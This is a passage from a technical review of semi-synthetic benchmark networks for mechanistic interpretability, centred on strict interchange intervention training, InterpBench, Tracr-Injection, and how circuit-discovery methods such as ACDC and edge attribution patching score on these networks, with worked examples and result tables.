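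h₁ = 0.45A + 0.05B and h₂ = 0.05A + 0.5B,

and answers "true" if they add up to more than 1. This is correct for all four inputs. The researchers want h₁ to carry A and h₂ to carry B. Take the base "A false, B true" and paste in h₁ from the source "A true, B false". In the program, both variables are now true, so the answer should be "true". In the network, the sum is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so it answers "false".

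There are 32 such swaps (16 ordered pairs of inputs for each of two variables), and the network disagrees with the program on six, so its interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on which the two agree, is 81.25%. One IIT update raised this to 100% and left the network's answers to the four inputs without swaps unchanged.

If the IIT loss is zero over all pairs of inputs, swapping a variable has the same effect in the program and in the network. Researchers normally check only a sample of pairs, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs. Even frac_prevs, with 1,364 possible inputs, has about 1.9 million pairs to check for each variable.

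The method also works on larger networks. In one experiment, an image network saw four handwritten digits, one of which indicated which of the other three to report. The test images put digits in positions where they had never appeared during training. After ordinary training, the network got none of the test images right, and its interchange intervention accuracy on them was 20.6%. With IIT, it got 93.9% of them right, and its interchange intervention accuracy was 94.9%. In another experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained the language model BERT to judge how two sentences were logically related. Extra training examples made its answers nearly perfect but left its interchange intervention accuracy very low, so good generalisation did not mean that the model was following the intended program.

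### The loophole and the strictness loss

IIT intervenes only on the parts of the network that should carry a variable, so, as Gupta and colleagues point out, the rest of the network can do some of the computation unnoticed. Their example is a program that computes 3x + 2 and a network with three components, only one of which belongs to the circuit.

This could go wrong, for example, in a network that adds the outputs of three components. The first component, which is the circuit, outputs x. The second reads the first's output and outputs 2x, and the third always outputs 2, so the network outputs 3x + 2.

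Suppose the base input is x = 1, for which the right answer is 5, and the source input is x = 4. Pasting the first component's activation from the source sets that component to 4. The second component doubles this to 8, and the output is 4 + 8 + 2 = 14, which matches the program's output for x = 4, so the IIT loss is zero. Pasting only the second component's activation gives 1 + 8 + 2 = 11 instead of 5, so this component affects the answer too. A discovery method that included it in the circuit would be right but would be scored as wrong under the answer key.

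Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) closes the loophole by also swapping the activations of components outside the circuit. These swaps should not change the answer, so training penalizes the network if they do. In the example, the squared error would be (11 − 5)² = 36, and training would move the second component's computation into the first.

The full method uses three losses, each summed over pairs of a base b and a source s:

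L_IIT = Σ Loss(P(b; V from s), N(b; C_V from s))

L_strict = Σ Loss(y, N(b; U from s))

L_behaviour = Σ Loss(y, N(b))

P is the program, N is the network and y is the correct answer for the base input. V is a variable in P, C_V is the network component that should represent it, and U is a component outside the circuit. The first loss makes the circuit's components behave like the program's variables, the second stops other components from influencing the answer, and the third is the ordinary training loss. Loss(·,·) is cross-entropy when the network outputs labels and squared error when it outputs numbers.

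The strictness loss does not penalize the third component, which always outputs 2, because swapping in its value from another input changes nothing. Replacing that value with zero, however, would change the answer from 5 to 3. Components outside the circuit can therefore still contribute a constant, and zero ablation finds such effects in the finished networks.

To test whether the strictness loss was necessary, Gupta and colleagues trained networks for 16 tasks with and without it. The loss nearly eliminated the large effects that several components outside the circuit otherwise had on the output. The worst case among networks trained with the loss was frac_prevs, where replacing a component outside the circuit changed up to 9% of the outputs by at least 0.05, even though the strictness loss had ten times the weight of the other two losses. For comparison, replacing either component of the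 circuit changed every output.

### Building InterpBench

InterpBench contains 86 networks trained in this way. One does indirect object identification, and the other 85 follow circuits that Tracr compiled from RASP programs. GPT-4 wrote 26 of these programs, and the other 59 come from TracrBench, a published collection. The programs' tasks include reversing a sequence, removing consecutive duplicates, checking whether numbers are prime and flagging spam by its keywords. The paper's evaluation covers the indirect object identification network and 16 others that Gupta and colleagues call the main ones. They added the remaining 69 later.

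Each MLP layer in the compiled network corresponds to the MLP layer at the same depth in the new one, and each attention head corresponds to a randomly chosen head in the same layer. Compiled networks usually have one or two heads per layer and the new ones have up to four, so some of the new heads are not part of the circuit.

The heads in the new networks have half as many dimensions as the compiled ones. The residual stream is as wide as all the heads in a layer combined, and each MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. For example, four heads of 8 dimensions each would give a stream of 32 dimensions and 128 neurons per MLP layer.

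The network for indirect object identification has six layers of four heads and a 64-dimensional residual stream. It follows a simplified version of the circuit found in GPT-2 small, with a whole layer assigned to each of three steps. The first step finds a name that occurs twice, the second passes on which name it was, and the third raises the scores of all other names.

Training of the 16 main networks continued until, on the validation data, every swap inside the circuit had the same effect as in the compiled network and no swap outside it changed the answer. Each task had 20,000 to 120,000 random training inputs and a validation set a fifth of that size. Some of the later networks fell slightly short. For example, in a network that counts how often each token occurs, the answer stayed the same in 99.6% of the swaps outside the circuit.

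Training usually took between one and eight hours on one graphics processor, but *MIB* (2025) reports 70 hours on a single H100 for a similar indirect-object network in another benchmark. For *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), Tan, Maynard and colleagues applied the same procedure to 30 TracrBench programs. One did not compile in time, and 21 of the trained networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on held-out inputs, which left eight. Gupta and colleagues had also found that results varied widely between training runs for some programs and hardly at all for others. Researchers therefore cannot count on getting a circuit for a particular program.

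The answer key identifies the components in the circuit, but it is less definite about what each one computes. SIIT swaps the whole output of a head or an MLP layer and checks only the final answer. In frac_prevs, the first MLP layer is supposed to mark each "x". It could instead pass on the letter at each position and leave the attention head to pick out each "x". Every swap would still have the right effect, and both components would still belong to the circuit. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* adds labels for each component's role, based on the RASP source. Here, a label such as "marks each x" would be wrong even though the list of components was right.

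### How natural the new networks are

Gupta and colleagues offer two main measurements of realism. Both compare a natural network, trained only to do the task, with a compiled one, one trained with SIIT and one trained with IIT alone:

| Network | KL divergence from natural weights (one task) | Correlation with natural accuracy (average of five tasks) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tracr | 6.87 | 0.57 |
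| SIIT | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| IIT without strictness | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The first measurement compares histograms of the weights. If a share pᵢ of one network's weights falls into bin i and a share qᵢ of the other's does, the KL divergence is

Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ),

which is zero when the histograms are identical. With only two bins, "close to zero" and "everything else", suppose 95% of one network's weights are close to zero. If 90% of the other's are too, the divergence is about 0.02, but if only 5% are, it is about 2.65. Tracr's large value reflects its many exact zeros, which neither of the trained networks has.

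This is good evidence that SIIT removes the zeros, but it shows little else. It comes from a single task, frac_prevs. A histogram also ignores where each weight is, so shuffling all the weights in the natural network would destroy its algorithm but leave the divergence at zero. Since all three trained networks start from random weights, their histograms might look alike whatever they learned, and an untrained network might score well too.

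The second measurement tests whether a discovery method gives similar results on the different networks. Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC at a range of thresholds. At each threshold, they replaced the activation of every component ACDC had rejected with its average, then measured the network's accuracy. This gave a curve of accuracy against threshold for each network, and they calculated how strongly the other networks' curves correlated with the natural network's.

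A high correlation means that two networks' accuracies rise and fall at the same thresholds, but not that they are equally high. If one network scored 90%, 80% and 50% at three thresholds and another scored 60%, 50% and 20%, the correlation would be 1. A separate comparison averaged accuracy over all thresholds. Across the 16 main tasks, the SIIT and natural networks had the most similar averages.

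The correlations in the table are averages over only five tasks. But in a plot of 11 randomly chosen tasks, SIIT was consistently closer than Tracr to the natural networks, so their ranking seems fairly reliable. It is harder to tell whether 0.80 is high. If two natural networks trained from different random starting weights also correlated at about 0.80, there would be no room for improvement, but Gupta and colleagues do not report that correlation.

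To make the comparison fair, both measurements used specially trained networks instead of the released InterpBench networks. These had the same architecture as Tracr's, and each component corresponded to one compiled component. The released networks have extra heads and different widths, so judging their realism from these measurements is partly an extrapolation.

IIT without the strictness loss looks slightly more natural than SIIT on both measures, but the researchers consider the differences too small to support any strong claim. They suggest that the higher correlation may come from the components that IIT leaves unconstrained. If so, the strictness loss makes the known circuit a more reliable reference for testing but makes the network somewhat less realistic. That would make sense, because ordinary training does nothing to keep components out of a computation.

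### Several circuits in one network

Each InterpBench network does only one task, so its neurons are unlikely to serve several unrelated functions. In 2024, two researchers, one of whom had worked on InterpBench, trained networks in which several known circuits ran through the same MLP layers. They hoped this would make the neurons polysemantic, so that other researchers could test sparse autoencoders on the networks.

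They wrote circuits by hand for four tasks: checking whether brackets are balanced, checking whether there are more opening than closing brackets, removing consecutive duplicates, and removing any token that has appeared before. They first trained a separate network on each task to make sure a transformer could follow the circuit. When they then combined the tasks, an extra token at the start of each input indicated which task to do, and they assigned a spare attention head to read it. The circuits shared MLP layers but not attention heads.

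Combining tasks complicated the interventions. Swapping the task token can give the network an input that doesn't fit the new task, such as a string of letters for the bracket task, so the program has no correct answer to use as a target. To fix this, the researchers had the program replace any token that did not belong to the task with a random one that did.

They also changed SIIT to update the weights once per batch, using the sum of its three losses. The original version makes a separate update for each loss, which worried them because each update moves the network towards the minimum of a different loss. Summing the losses had worked badly in the past, and they traced the problem to the optimiser, Adam, which scales its steps by an average of past squared gradients. With the usual setting, this average covers about the last 1,000 steps. Shortening it to about 10 steps made the single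 update work.

The more important change addresses backup behaviour, which the original strictness loss can miss because it replaces one component at a time. In the network for 3x + 2, for example, two components outside the circuit might both compute 2x, and a later step might ignore whichever one disagrees with the first component. Replacing either of them would leave the answer correct, so the loss would be zero even though the network depends on the pair. The new version selects each component outside the circuit with a probability of 50% and replaces all the selected ones together. It would replace both copies in about a quarter of the training steps and so expose the dependence. The researchers presented this as a precaution and did not show that earlier networks had learned such backups.

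Gupta and colleagues adopted both changes for the 69 later InterpBench networks, but the 16 main networks predate the changes. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) independently tested ten of the later networks. They replaced everything that came from outside the circuit with its value on another input, and the networks still gave their original answers in 97.33% to 100% of cases. This test is harder than replacing one component, and the result supports using the known circuits as the answer key for these ten networks. However, all ten networks output labels. Networks that output numbers, such as the one for frac_prevs, can fail badly when a researcher replaces everything outside the circuit with averages.

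InterpBench's list of circuit connections is less reliable than its list of circuit components. Geng and colleagues found that keeping only the listed connections could leave out contributions that the circuit's components make. They had to keep every outgoing connection of every component in the circuit to reproduce the benchmark's own results.

The multi-circuit project never established whether its main idea worked. The two researchers said they had not had time to test for polysemantic neurons, and they never trained the sparse autoencoders. Sharing an MLP layer does not force tasks to share neurons, since a layer with 128 neurons could give each of two tasks its own 64. The researchers also noted that if a sparse autoencoder fails to find the expected features, the autoencoder may be at fault, or SIIT may not have produced those features. Checking directly which neurons respond during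 each task would be a simple first step.

### Putting a known algorithm into a language model

The same researchers asked whether further training could make a pretrained model do a task entirely with its known circuit. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes something close to this for indirect object identification in GPT-2. In one step of the published circuit, certain heads send the name movers a signal about which name not to copy. Swapping these heads' output had the predicted effect 64.5% of the time in the unmodified model and 93.0% of the time after the extra training (the average of three runs with 200 pairs of prompts each). The training made the circuit a better, though still imperfect, description of the model.

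Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025), in *Tracr-Injection*, instead start with an algorithm that the language model does not have. They compile a RASP program with Tracr and then fine-tune GPT-2-large so that its residual stream contains the compiled network's residual stream. Their loss is the sum of three terms with equal weight:

L = L_task + L_alg + L_text.

L_task rewards correct answers. L_text penalises changes in the model's predictions on ordinary web text, so that it does not forget what it knew. L_alg compares the two residual streams:

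L_alg = (1/k) Σᵢ [1 − cos(Mhᵢ, cᵢ)].

Here k is the number of layers in the compiled network, hᵢ is the language model's stream after layer i, and cᵢ is the compiled network's. M is a linear map, learned at the same time, that converts the wide stream into the narrow one. The term is zero when the converted hᵢ points in the same direction as cᵢ at every layer.

This alone would not make the model use the variables, since it could store them and get its answer some other way. So during training, the researchers keep the part of the stream after layer k that M can read and replace the rest with the corresponding part from a different example. Information about the right answer then has to go through the readable part, at least at that point.

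They tried three algorithms. The first checks whether each type of bracket is balanced on its own, so that "[(])" counts as correct. The second adds two whole numbers, and the third counts how often "x" occurs in a sequence of letters. The table compares their method with ordinary fine-tuning, which uses only the first and last loss terms:

| Task | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Tracr-Injection |
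| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brackets | 0.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Addition | 0.1% | 99.7% | 95.0% |
| Counting | 0.0% | 99.8% | 99.2% |

The model's other abilities hardly changed. Its perplexity on Shakespeare, a measure of how badly it predicts the text, rose from 569.7 to at most 572.4.

To check whether the model's activations contained the program's variables, Vergara-Browne and Soto applied M to the activations and read off the largest entry for each variable. For the bracket task, this turned raw activations that looked like noise into a table of running counts for each type of bracket at each token.

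To test whether the model used the variables, they added random noise to the directions that held the program's answer, and compared this with adding noise to the same number of randomly chosen directions. Noise of any size did more damage in the answer's directions. They ran this test only on the bracket task and describe the result as partial evidence. The test also covered only the final answer, not the intermediate counts, so the model could store correct counts for each type of bracket without using them to decide whether the brackets balance.

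Inputs unlike those in training give a better idea of whether the model runs the program:

| New inputs | Could the compiled program handle them? | Ordinary fine-tuning | Tracr-Injection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brackets, with the last one missing | yes | 75.3% | 96.6% |
| Brackets, three times as long | no | 88.6% | 98.5% |
| Brackets, with a new type added | no | 84.3% | 99.1% |
| Addition, with carries all the way along | yes | 49.1% | 47.8% |
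| Counting, with only "x" | yes | 33.3% | 21.9% |
| Counting, with "z" in place of "y" | yes | 3.0% | 4.6% |

The counting program ignores every letter except "x", so replacing "y" with "z" should make no difference. But the replacement cut the model's accuracy from 99.2% to 4.6%, so the model is not running the program on these inputs. On brackets, it did much better than the ordinarily fine-tuned model, but it also succeeded on inputs that the compiled program cannot handle, which suggests that its algorithm differs from the program there too. That extra ability would be welcome in a language model, but it is a problem when the model is supposed to follow a known algorithm so that interpretability methods can be checked against it.

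Tracr-Injection's ground truth is much less firm than InterpBench's. SIIT checks each component of the circuit by swapping its activation and comparing the result with the program's, and it checks that the other components do not affect the output. Tracr-Injection mostly checks that the right values are present. It does not identify which heads and MLP layers compute them, so using it to score a circuit discovery method would take further work. It could still test probes on inputs similar to the training data, since probes only need to find the variables.

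However, the algorithm sits inside a real language model, alongside all the model's other features and tasks, which is not true of any InterpBench network. Vergara-Browne and Soto say that more work is needed before the method truly injects a mechanism. They suggest teaching the model the causal relations between the program's variables, as IIT does, in addition to the variables' values.

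## What still separates semi-synthetic models from naturally trained ones

SIIT gives a network a known circuit and weights that look like those of a trained network. People disagree about whether this makes the network realistic enough for testing interpretability methods. Gupta and colleagues call the InterpBench networks "realistic for their size", but add that the networks are very small, that each does only one algorithmic task, and that results on them may not hold for the larger models researchers care about.

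Weight statistics probably matter less for testing than they seem to. ACDC, for example, doesn't use the distribution of weights. Its results depend on the circuit's size and on what the other components do when ACDC removes part of the circuit. A network with natural-looking weights can still differ greatly from a language model in both respects.

### Small circuits and duplicates

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (June 2026) introduces AgenticInterpBench, a set of 84 InterpBench networks with every circuit component labelled. The circuits contain 163 components in total, with 1 to 10 per circuit and an average of 1.94. By comparison, the published circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small has 26 attention heads.

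Of the 163 components, 43 are attention components and 120 are MLP layers, so at least 41 of the 84 circuits contain no attention. These circuits process each token separately, so a method that cannot trace information between tokens could still find them.

It is also easy to get a high score on a very small circuit. Take a network with two layers, each with four heads and an MLP layer, whose circuit is a single MLP layer. Suppose a rule gives every MLP layer a score of 1 and every head a score of 0 without looking at the network. It ranks the circuit above eight of the nine other components and ties with the ninth, for an AUROC of 8.5/9, or about 0.94. (Gupta and colleagues score connections instead of components, so the rule's score on the actual benchmark would be different.)

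Many of the circuits are also the same. Tan and colleagues wanted to train a discovery method on some InterpBench networks and test it on others, so they checked for duplicate circuits. They started with 84 networks, leaving out those for indirect object identification. They set aside 48 because each had the same circuit as one of eight others, so 56 of the networks share just eight circuits. They also set aside one network because the released model was defective. The other 83 have at most 35 distinct circuits.

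InterpBench probably has so many duplicates because several of its tasks need only one MLP layer. It has separate networks for doubling each number, cubing it, and taking its square root, sine or cosine. A discovery method that finds this layer in the doubling network will probably find it in the others too, so a high average over all the networks is weaker evidence than it would be if their circuits differed. The duplicates matter less when researchers test whether a method can explain what a component does, because doubling a number and taking its square root need different explanations.

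Some InterpBench circuits are larger. In the 16 networks that Tan and colleagues kept for testing, the median circuit had 16 nodes and 18 connections, and the largest had 43 nodes and 66 connections. These counts are higher partly because a head's query, key, value and output count as separate nodes.

Evan Anders, one of the two researchers who trained several circuits into one network in 2024, reviewed the InterpBench tasks available at the time and found that some did not work as intended and others were pure memorisation. Anders named five tasks as the most robust, including frac_prevs.

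Even the network for indirect object identification is tiny. If it has InterpBench's usual proportions, its attention and MLP layers contain about 300,000 weights. GPT-2 small, the smallest of the four natural models in *MIB*, has 117 million parameters, and the largest has 8 billion.

Tan and colleagues point out another difference, which is that the networks they studied have no layer normalisation, because they inherit Tracr's architecture. Suppose one component writes W_out·a into the residual stream and a later one reads the stream through a matrix W_in. The first component then contributes exactly

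W_in W_out a

to what the second one reads, and W_in W_out is a fixed matrix that anyone can calculate from the weights. In most language models, normalisation also rescales this contribution by an amount that depends on the input. One of the methods that Tan and colleagues tested scores each connection using features of this matrix. On a language model, the matrix would describe the connection less exactly, so the method might do worse there for a reason that InterpBench cannot reveal.

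### A certain circuit or a redundant one

In trained models, several components often share a job, or take over part of it when a researcher removes the component that normally does it. SIIT trains networks not to do either.

To see why, suppose two heads both pass on the same number, and the network outputs

s·v₁ + (1 − s)·v₂,

where v₁ and v₂ are the numbers from the first and second heads, and s is the first head's share of the work. Only the first head belongs to the circuit. On the base input, both heads pass on v_b, so the output is v_b for any value of s. Ordinary training therefore has no reason to prefer one split to another.

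SIIT also swaps in activations from a source input, on which both heads pass on v_s:

- When it swaps the second head, the strictness loss requires the output to stay at v_b. The actual output is s·v_b + (1 − s)·v_s.
- When it swaps the first head, the IIT loss requires the output to change to v_s. The actual output is s·v_s + (1 − s)·v_b.

In both cases the squared error is

(1 − s)²(v_s − v_b)²,

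which is zero for every pair of inputs only if s = 1. Training therefore moves all the work into the first head.

SIIT also penalises a backup that switches on only when needed. Suppose the second head normally adds nothing but restores the original answer whenever the first head's output changes. When SIIT swaps the first head's output, the model's output stays at v_b instead of changing to v_s, which increases the IIT loss.

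These penalties make the answer key reliable. If the second head did half the computation, a key that listed only the first would be wrong. But the penalties also remove redundancy, one of the main things that makes circuits hard to find in language models. Overlooking backups, such as those for the name movers in GPT-2 small, would barely lower a method's score on InterpBench, which should contain few of them.

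Gupta and colleagues measured how often swapping a single component changed the model's answer. In their network for indirect object identification, the median was 99% for components in the circuit, and no component outside it exceeded 0.1%. In GPT-2 small, the medians were 1.4% inside the published circuit and 0.8% outside it. Some of this gap may come from the way they assigned the circuit, since each step in their network has a whole layer to itself, whereas the GPT-2 circuit consists of single heads.

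The conflict also appears during training. Gupta and colleagues varied the weight of the strictness loss on four tasks. Components outside the circuit affected the answer more often when the weight was too low, and the circuit's own components matched the program less well when it was too high. On average, the strictness loss worked best at half the weight of the other two losses. Anders describes a related conflict in which the ordinary training loss encourages the network to use all of its components to get the right answer, while the strictness loss encourages it to do without most of them.

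A researcher could allow some redundancy while keeping the strictness loss by assigning one variable to a group of heads and letting them divide the work in any way. The network for indirect object identification already allows this within each layer. But the answer key for such a group doesn't specify which of its heads matter.

Another option is to write the redundancy into the program, for example by having it compute a variable twice and use the second copy if the first is missing. SIIT could then train a network with a known backup. This would probably be a useful test, although a designed backup might be easier to find than one that arises in training.

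The AgenticInterpBench study also included a natural circuit from the language model Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers. It has ten components, more than five times the benchmark average. Some of its heads carry the same information redundantly, and others act as backups. Some components seem important when researchers convert their activations directly into predicted words, but intervening on them has little effect. The researchers had to work out for themselves what each component does, so the answer key for this more realistic case is less certain.

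### Too few features for superposition

InterpBench's networks probably have too few features for superposition, which is why Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders on them.

The closest later measurement comes from *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, which estimates how many features a layer represents. The researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the layer and add up how active each dictionary entry is over many inputs. If entry i accounts for a share pᵢ of the total activity, the effective number of features is

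F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ).

They then divide F by the number of neurons to get the number of features per neuron. A result above 1 indicates superposition. For example, four equally active entries give F = 4, or 2 features per neuron in a layer of two neurons. If one entry accounts for half the activity and the other three for a sixth each, F is about 3.5.

On toy models with known features, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the true amount of superposition. When the researchers compressed networks trained on algorithmic tasks, the ratio stayed at or below 1. They suggest that the features in these tasks are active too often. Two overlapping features interfere only when both are active. If each is active on a quarter of inputs, independently of the other, both are active on one input in 16. If each is active on one input in a thousand, both are active on one in a million, so overlapping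 them causes almost no interference.

Language has many rare features, such as whether a passage cites a particular law, while an algorithmic task has only a few letters and positions, which appear constantly. Features can still overlap, as the position codes do in the compressed frac_prevs, but that overlap causes unusually little interference because the codes are never active together. If InterpBench's tasks behave like the ones in this study, narrowing the networks would not be enough to produce the kind of superposition researchers expect in language models.

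The measure would also be a poor source of ground truth for testing autoencoders, because it uses an autoencoder to count the features. If the autoencoder missed some features or split others, the count would be wrong.

Anders considered creating polysemantic neurons more directly, by assigning several of the program's variables to subspaces that all involve the same few neurons. This would force those neurons to serve several purposes. Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso decided against it because they wanted polysemanticity to arise naturally from training. Forcing it would have given them a more certain answer key, but the neurons might have combined their purposes in a way that training would not.

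### Other kinds of ablation

Gupta and colleagues trained their networks by swapping activations between inputs, so the networks should pass tests of that kind most easily. The researchers also tried two kinds of ablation that they had not used in training.

Replacing one component at a time with its average gave nearly the same results as swapping. Most components outside the circuits had no effect. The largest effect came from one in frac_prevs, which changed 9% of the outputs.

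Zeroing components had larger effects. In eight of the 16 main networks, zeroing a single component outside the circuit could change at least 1% of the outputs. In one of these networks, which subtracts the fraction of closing brackets so far from the fraction of opening ones, half of the components outside the circuit each changed at least 75% of the outputs when zeroed, and at least one changed all of them. In the network that detects spam keywords, zeroing a circuit component never changed the answer, but zeroing a component outside the circuit could change 10% of the answers, so a method that used zeroing would rank the wrong component first.

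This can happen because the strictness loss ignores constant contributions. Gupta and colleagues found that most of the outside components with large effects had small outputs that varied little, which fits this explanation. Exceptions included the last MLP layer of a network that counts words by length. The researchers do not yet understand what that layer does.

They suggest that the circuits may not be entirely correct, or that zero ablation may be unreliable, as many researchers already believe. Which interpretation is right depends partly on what counts as a circuit. If the network needs a constant to get the right answer, it is reasonable to count the component that supplies it as part of the algorithm. The InterpBench answer key leaves such components out, so a method that includes them would lose points because of a difference in definition.

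The hardest test replaces everything outside the circuit at once. If the circuit does all the work, the network should still give the right answers. The table shows its accuracy on six of the 16 tasks:

| Task | Type of output | Everything else set to its average | Everything else set to zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraction of "x" so far (frac_prevs) | number | 0.0% | 13.1% |
| Opening minus closing brackets | number | 52.5% | 24.8% |
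| Copy the input | label | 63.2% | 63.4% |
| Remove consecutive duplicates | label | 82.9% | 52.7% |
| Odd or even word length | label | 91.3% | 90.0% |
| Detect spam keywords | label | 100.0% | 99.5% |

The median for the 14 networks that output labels was about 90% with averages. In the network that copies its input, replacing any single component outside the circuit had almost no effect, but replacing all of them together made more than a third of its answers wrong. These components may have compensated for one another, which the original strictness loss could fail to detect.

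### Why frac_prevs scores zero

The 0% accuracy for frac_prevs partly reflects how Gupta and colleagues score numerical outputs, which they count as wrong if they differ from the original by 0.05 or more. Accuracy rises to 28.9% with a tolerance of 0.1, 84.1% with 0.25 and 98.9% with 0.5, so most outputs are off by between 0.1 and 0.5.

These are large errors for a network whose correct answers all lie between 0 and 1. For example, 1/3 and 1/2 differ by only 0.17, so an output off by 0.2 could look like the answer to a different input. A looser tolerance would raise the score but would not show that the circuit works properly without the rest of the network.

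The tolerance may also have hidden the problem during training. The network has eight components outside its circuit. Suppose that replacing any one of them moves the output by 0.03. Each replacement would pass the test by itself, but if all eight moved the output in the same direction, the total error would be 0.24. Small random errors would partly cancel, so they could not easily put nearly every output outside the tolerance. Gupta and colleagues do not establish whether the errors added up in one direction.

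Networks that output labels may depend on components outside the circuit in the same way, even if replacing those components doesn't lower accuracy. If the right label has a score of 5 and the next best has 1, the replacement could change these to 4 and 2 without changing the answer. The higher accuracies in the table are therefore not firm evidence that those circuits are more self-contained.

Gupta and colleagues reply that replacing many components' outputs at once can push any network far from its usual activations, and they expect realistic models to have the same problem. This is a fair point, especially when the outputs are replaced with zeros. An average can also be a value that the component never produces. If a component outputs 1 for half of the inputs and 0 for the rest, its average is 0.5, and later layers may never have learned to handle that value.

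Geng and colleagues tested ten later InterpBench networks and found that the answers rarely changed when the replacement values came from another input, which gives this reply some support. But these networks also differ from frac_prevs in that they output labels and their training replaced many outside components together. Running the same test on the original frac_prevs network would help show whether averages were the cause.

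InterpBench also includes a later version of frac_prevs that handles longer inputs and was trained with the joint replacements. Its answers stayed the same in 99.98% of swaps outside the circuit, so it is probably better for testing than the original.

This problem matters because researchers often judge a circuit in a language model by how well it performs when they ablate everything else. *MIB* uses a version of this test for its natural models because it has no known correct circuits for them. With mean ablation, the correct circuit in the original frac_prevs network could fail such a test.

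The answer key is also fairly coarse, because SIIT does not control whether a head does its job through where it attends or through how it transforms what it reads. Discovery methods often treat a head's query, key and value as separate parts. Gupta and colleagues therefore count the whole head as found if a method identifies any of these parts, so a method gets no extra credit for identifying the right one.

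### Programs that would not train

Training more networks would make the benchmark more varied, but Tan and colleagues got only eight usable ones from 30 more programs. Of the 29 networks they trained, 21 (72%) failed to behave like their program on new inputs.

This test checked only the networks' answers, which ordinary training usually gets right on simple tasks, so a network could pass without having the correct circuit. The results do not show whether longer training or different settings would have helped. InterpBench had already used 59 programs from the same collection, so the remaining ones may have been harder than average.

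The failures could also make the benchmark less varied than the programs it starts from. Five of the eight networks that passed belong to a single group of related tasks, whose circuits have at most four nodes even when a head's query, key, value and output are counted as separate nodes. If simple circuits are easier to train, a benchmark that keeps only the successes will mostly contain simple ones.

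Nobody has shown that SIIT can produce a network anywhere near the size of a modern language model. A larger network has more components outside the circuit, and training has to keep all of them from affecting the answer. Fine-tuning an existing language model avoids training from scratch, but so far it has produced circuits that are much less certain.

### Comparison of the four kinds of model

In this table, "compressed" refers to Lindner and colleagues' method, and "semi-synthetic" refers to InterpBench.

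| Property | Compiled | Compressed | Semi-synthetic | Naturally trained language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight statistics | Mostly exact zeros | Far fewer zeros, but idle components still output zero | Close to those of a small trained network | Determined by training, with few if any exact zeros |
| Superposition | None | Some in the residual stream, none in the MLP neurons | Probably little | Probably extensive, but researchers dispute how much |
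| Redundancy | None | None added | Mostly trained out, though components assigned to the same step can share work | Common |
| Number of tasks | One | One | One | Many |
| Size | Tiny (14 dimensions for frac_prevs) | Tiny (6 dimensions for frac_prevs) | Small (64 dimensions for indirect object identification), with about two components per circuit | From 117 million parameters in GPT-2 small to many billions |
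| Certainty of the circuit | Exact, including what every component computes | Components probably unchanged, but the way they store variables can change | Good for which components matter under swaps, weaker under other ablations and for what each component computes | Approximate, with no independent answer key |

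## Whether more realistic test models change the verdict on methods

The differences between test networks and language models may not matter much to a researcher who only wants to choose between methods. A method could have an AUROC of 0.95 on compiled networks and 0.70 on more realistic ones and still beat its rivals on both. If the ranking stays the same, researchers can use whichever networks are easiest to build, but if it changes, they could choose the wrong method by testing only on those networks.

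In Conmy and colleagues' tests of ACDC, replacing activations with zeros worked better than the alternative on compiled networks but mostly worse on language models. Those tests compared two settings of a single method, and there is less evidence about how different methods compare.

### The first ranking on InterpBench

Most of this evidence concerns four methods:

- ACDC deletes each connection whose removal barely changes the output.
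- Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn which parts of the network to keep, with a penalty for each part it keeps. The parts are whole components in the node-level version and connections in the edgewise version.
- Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of swapping each connection's activation by multiplying the change in the activation by the slope of the loss.
- The integrated-gradients version of edge attribution patching uses an average slope instead.

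Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC on both the compiled and the SIIT-trained versions of their tasks. When they scored whole components, ACDC did at least as well on the compiled version as on the SIIT-trained one for almost every task. When they scored connections, it did so for all but five tasks. They report this comparison only for ACDC, and other methods might also do worse on the SIIT-trained versions, so the result does not show whether realism changes the ranking of methods.

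The table compares ACDC with each of the other methods on the SIIT-trained networks for the 16 main tasks. The last column is the chance that ACDC has the higher AUROC when a task is picked at random for each method separately, with ties counting as half.

| Other method | p-value | Chance that ACDC scores higher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Node-level subnetwork probing | 0.0004 | 74% |
| Edgewise subnetwork probing | 0.028 | 54% |
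| Edge attribution patching | 0.00006 | 91% |
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.099 | 56% |

In Conmy and colleagues' earlier tests, ACDC and subnetwork probing did about equally well. On InterpBench, ACDC differed clearly from node-level subnetwork probing, but its difference from the edgewise version was small despite the low p-value. ACDC and integrated gradients did not differ significantly.

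The clearer result could come from the more realistic networks or from the larger number of tasks. Conmy and colleagues had five tasks, and a real difference between methods is easier to detect with 16. Running the same methods on the 16 compiled networks would show whether realism contributed.

The scoring may also have hurt node-level subnetwork probing. This method selects components, so Gupta and colleagues had to convert its selections into connections. They counted a connection as selected if the method had selected the components at both ends. If the true circuit runs from A to B to C, a method that correctly selects all three components is also treated as having selected a direct connection from A to C, which counts as an error.

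On the task of checking whether each word has an odd or even number of letters, however, every method except plain edge attribution patching beat ACDC, and Gupta and colleagues do not know why.

### Small gradients as a rival explanation

All four of the other methods beat plain edge attribution patching by a statistically significant margin. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the very small gradients in SIIT-trained networks may be the cause. If so, the method ranked last because of how the networks were trained, and the method could do much better on a language model.

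An example shows how a gradient can mislead. Suppose a component's activation a is 1 on the normal input and 0 on the altered one. The right label's score exceeds the wrong label's by

z = 20a − 10,

and the loss is the cross-entropy, log(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Swapping the activation changes z from 10 to −10 and raises the loss from almost zero to about 10. But at a = 1 the network is so confident that the slope of the loss is only about −0.0009. Edge attribution patching therefore estimates the effect of the swap as 0.0009 instead of 10.

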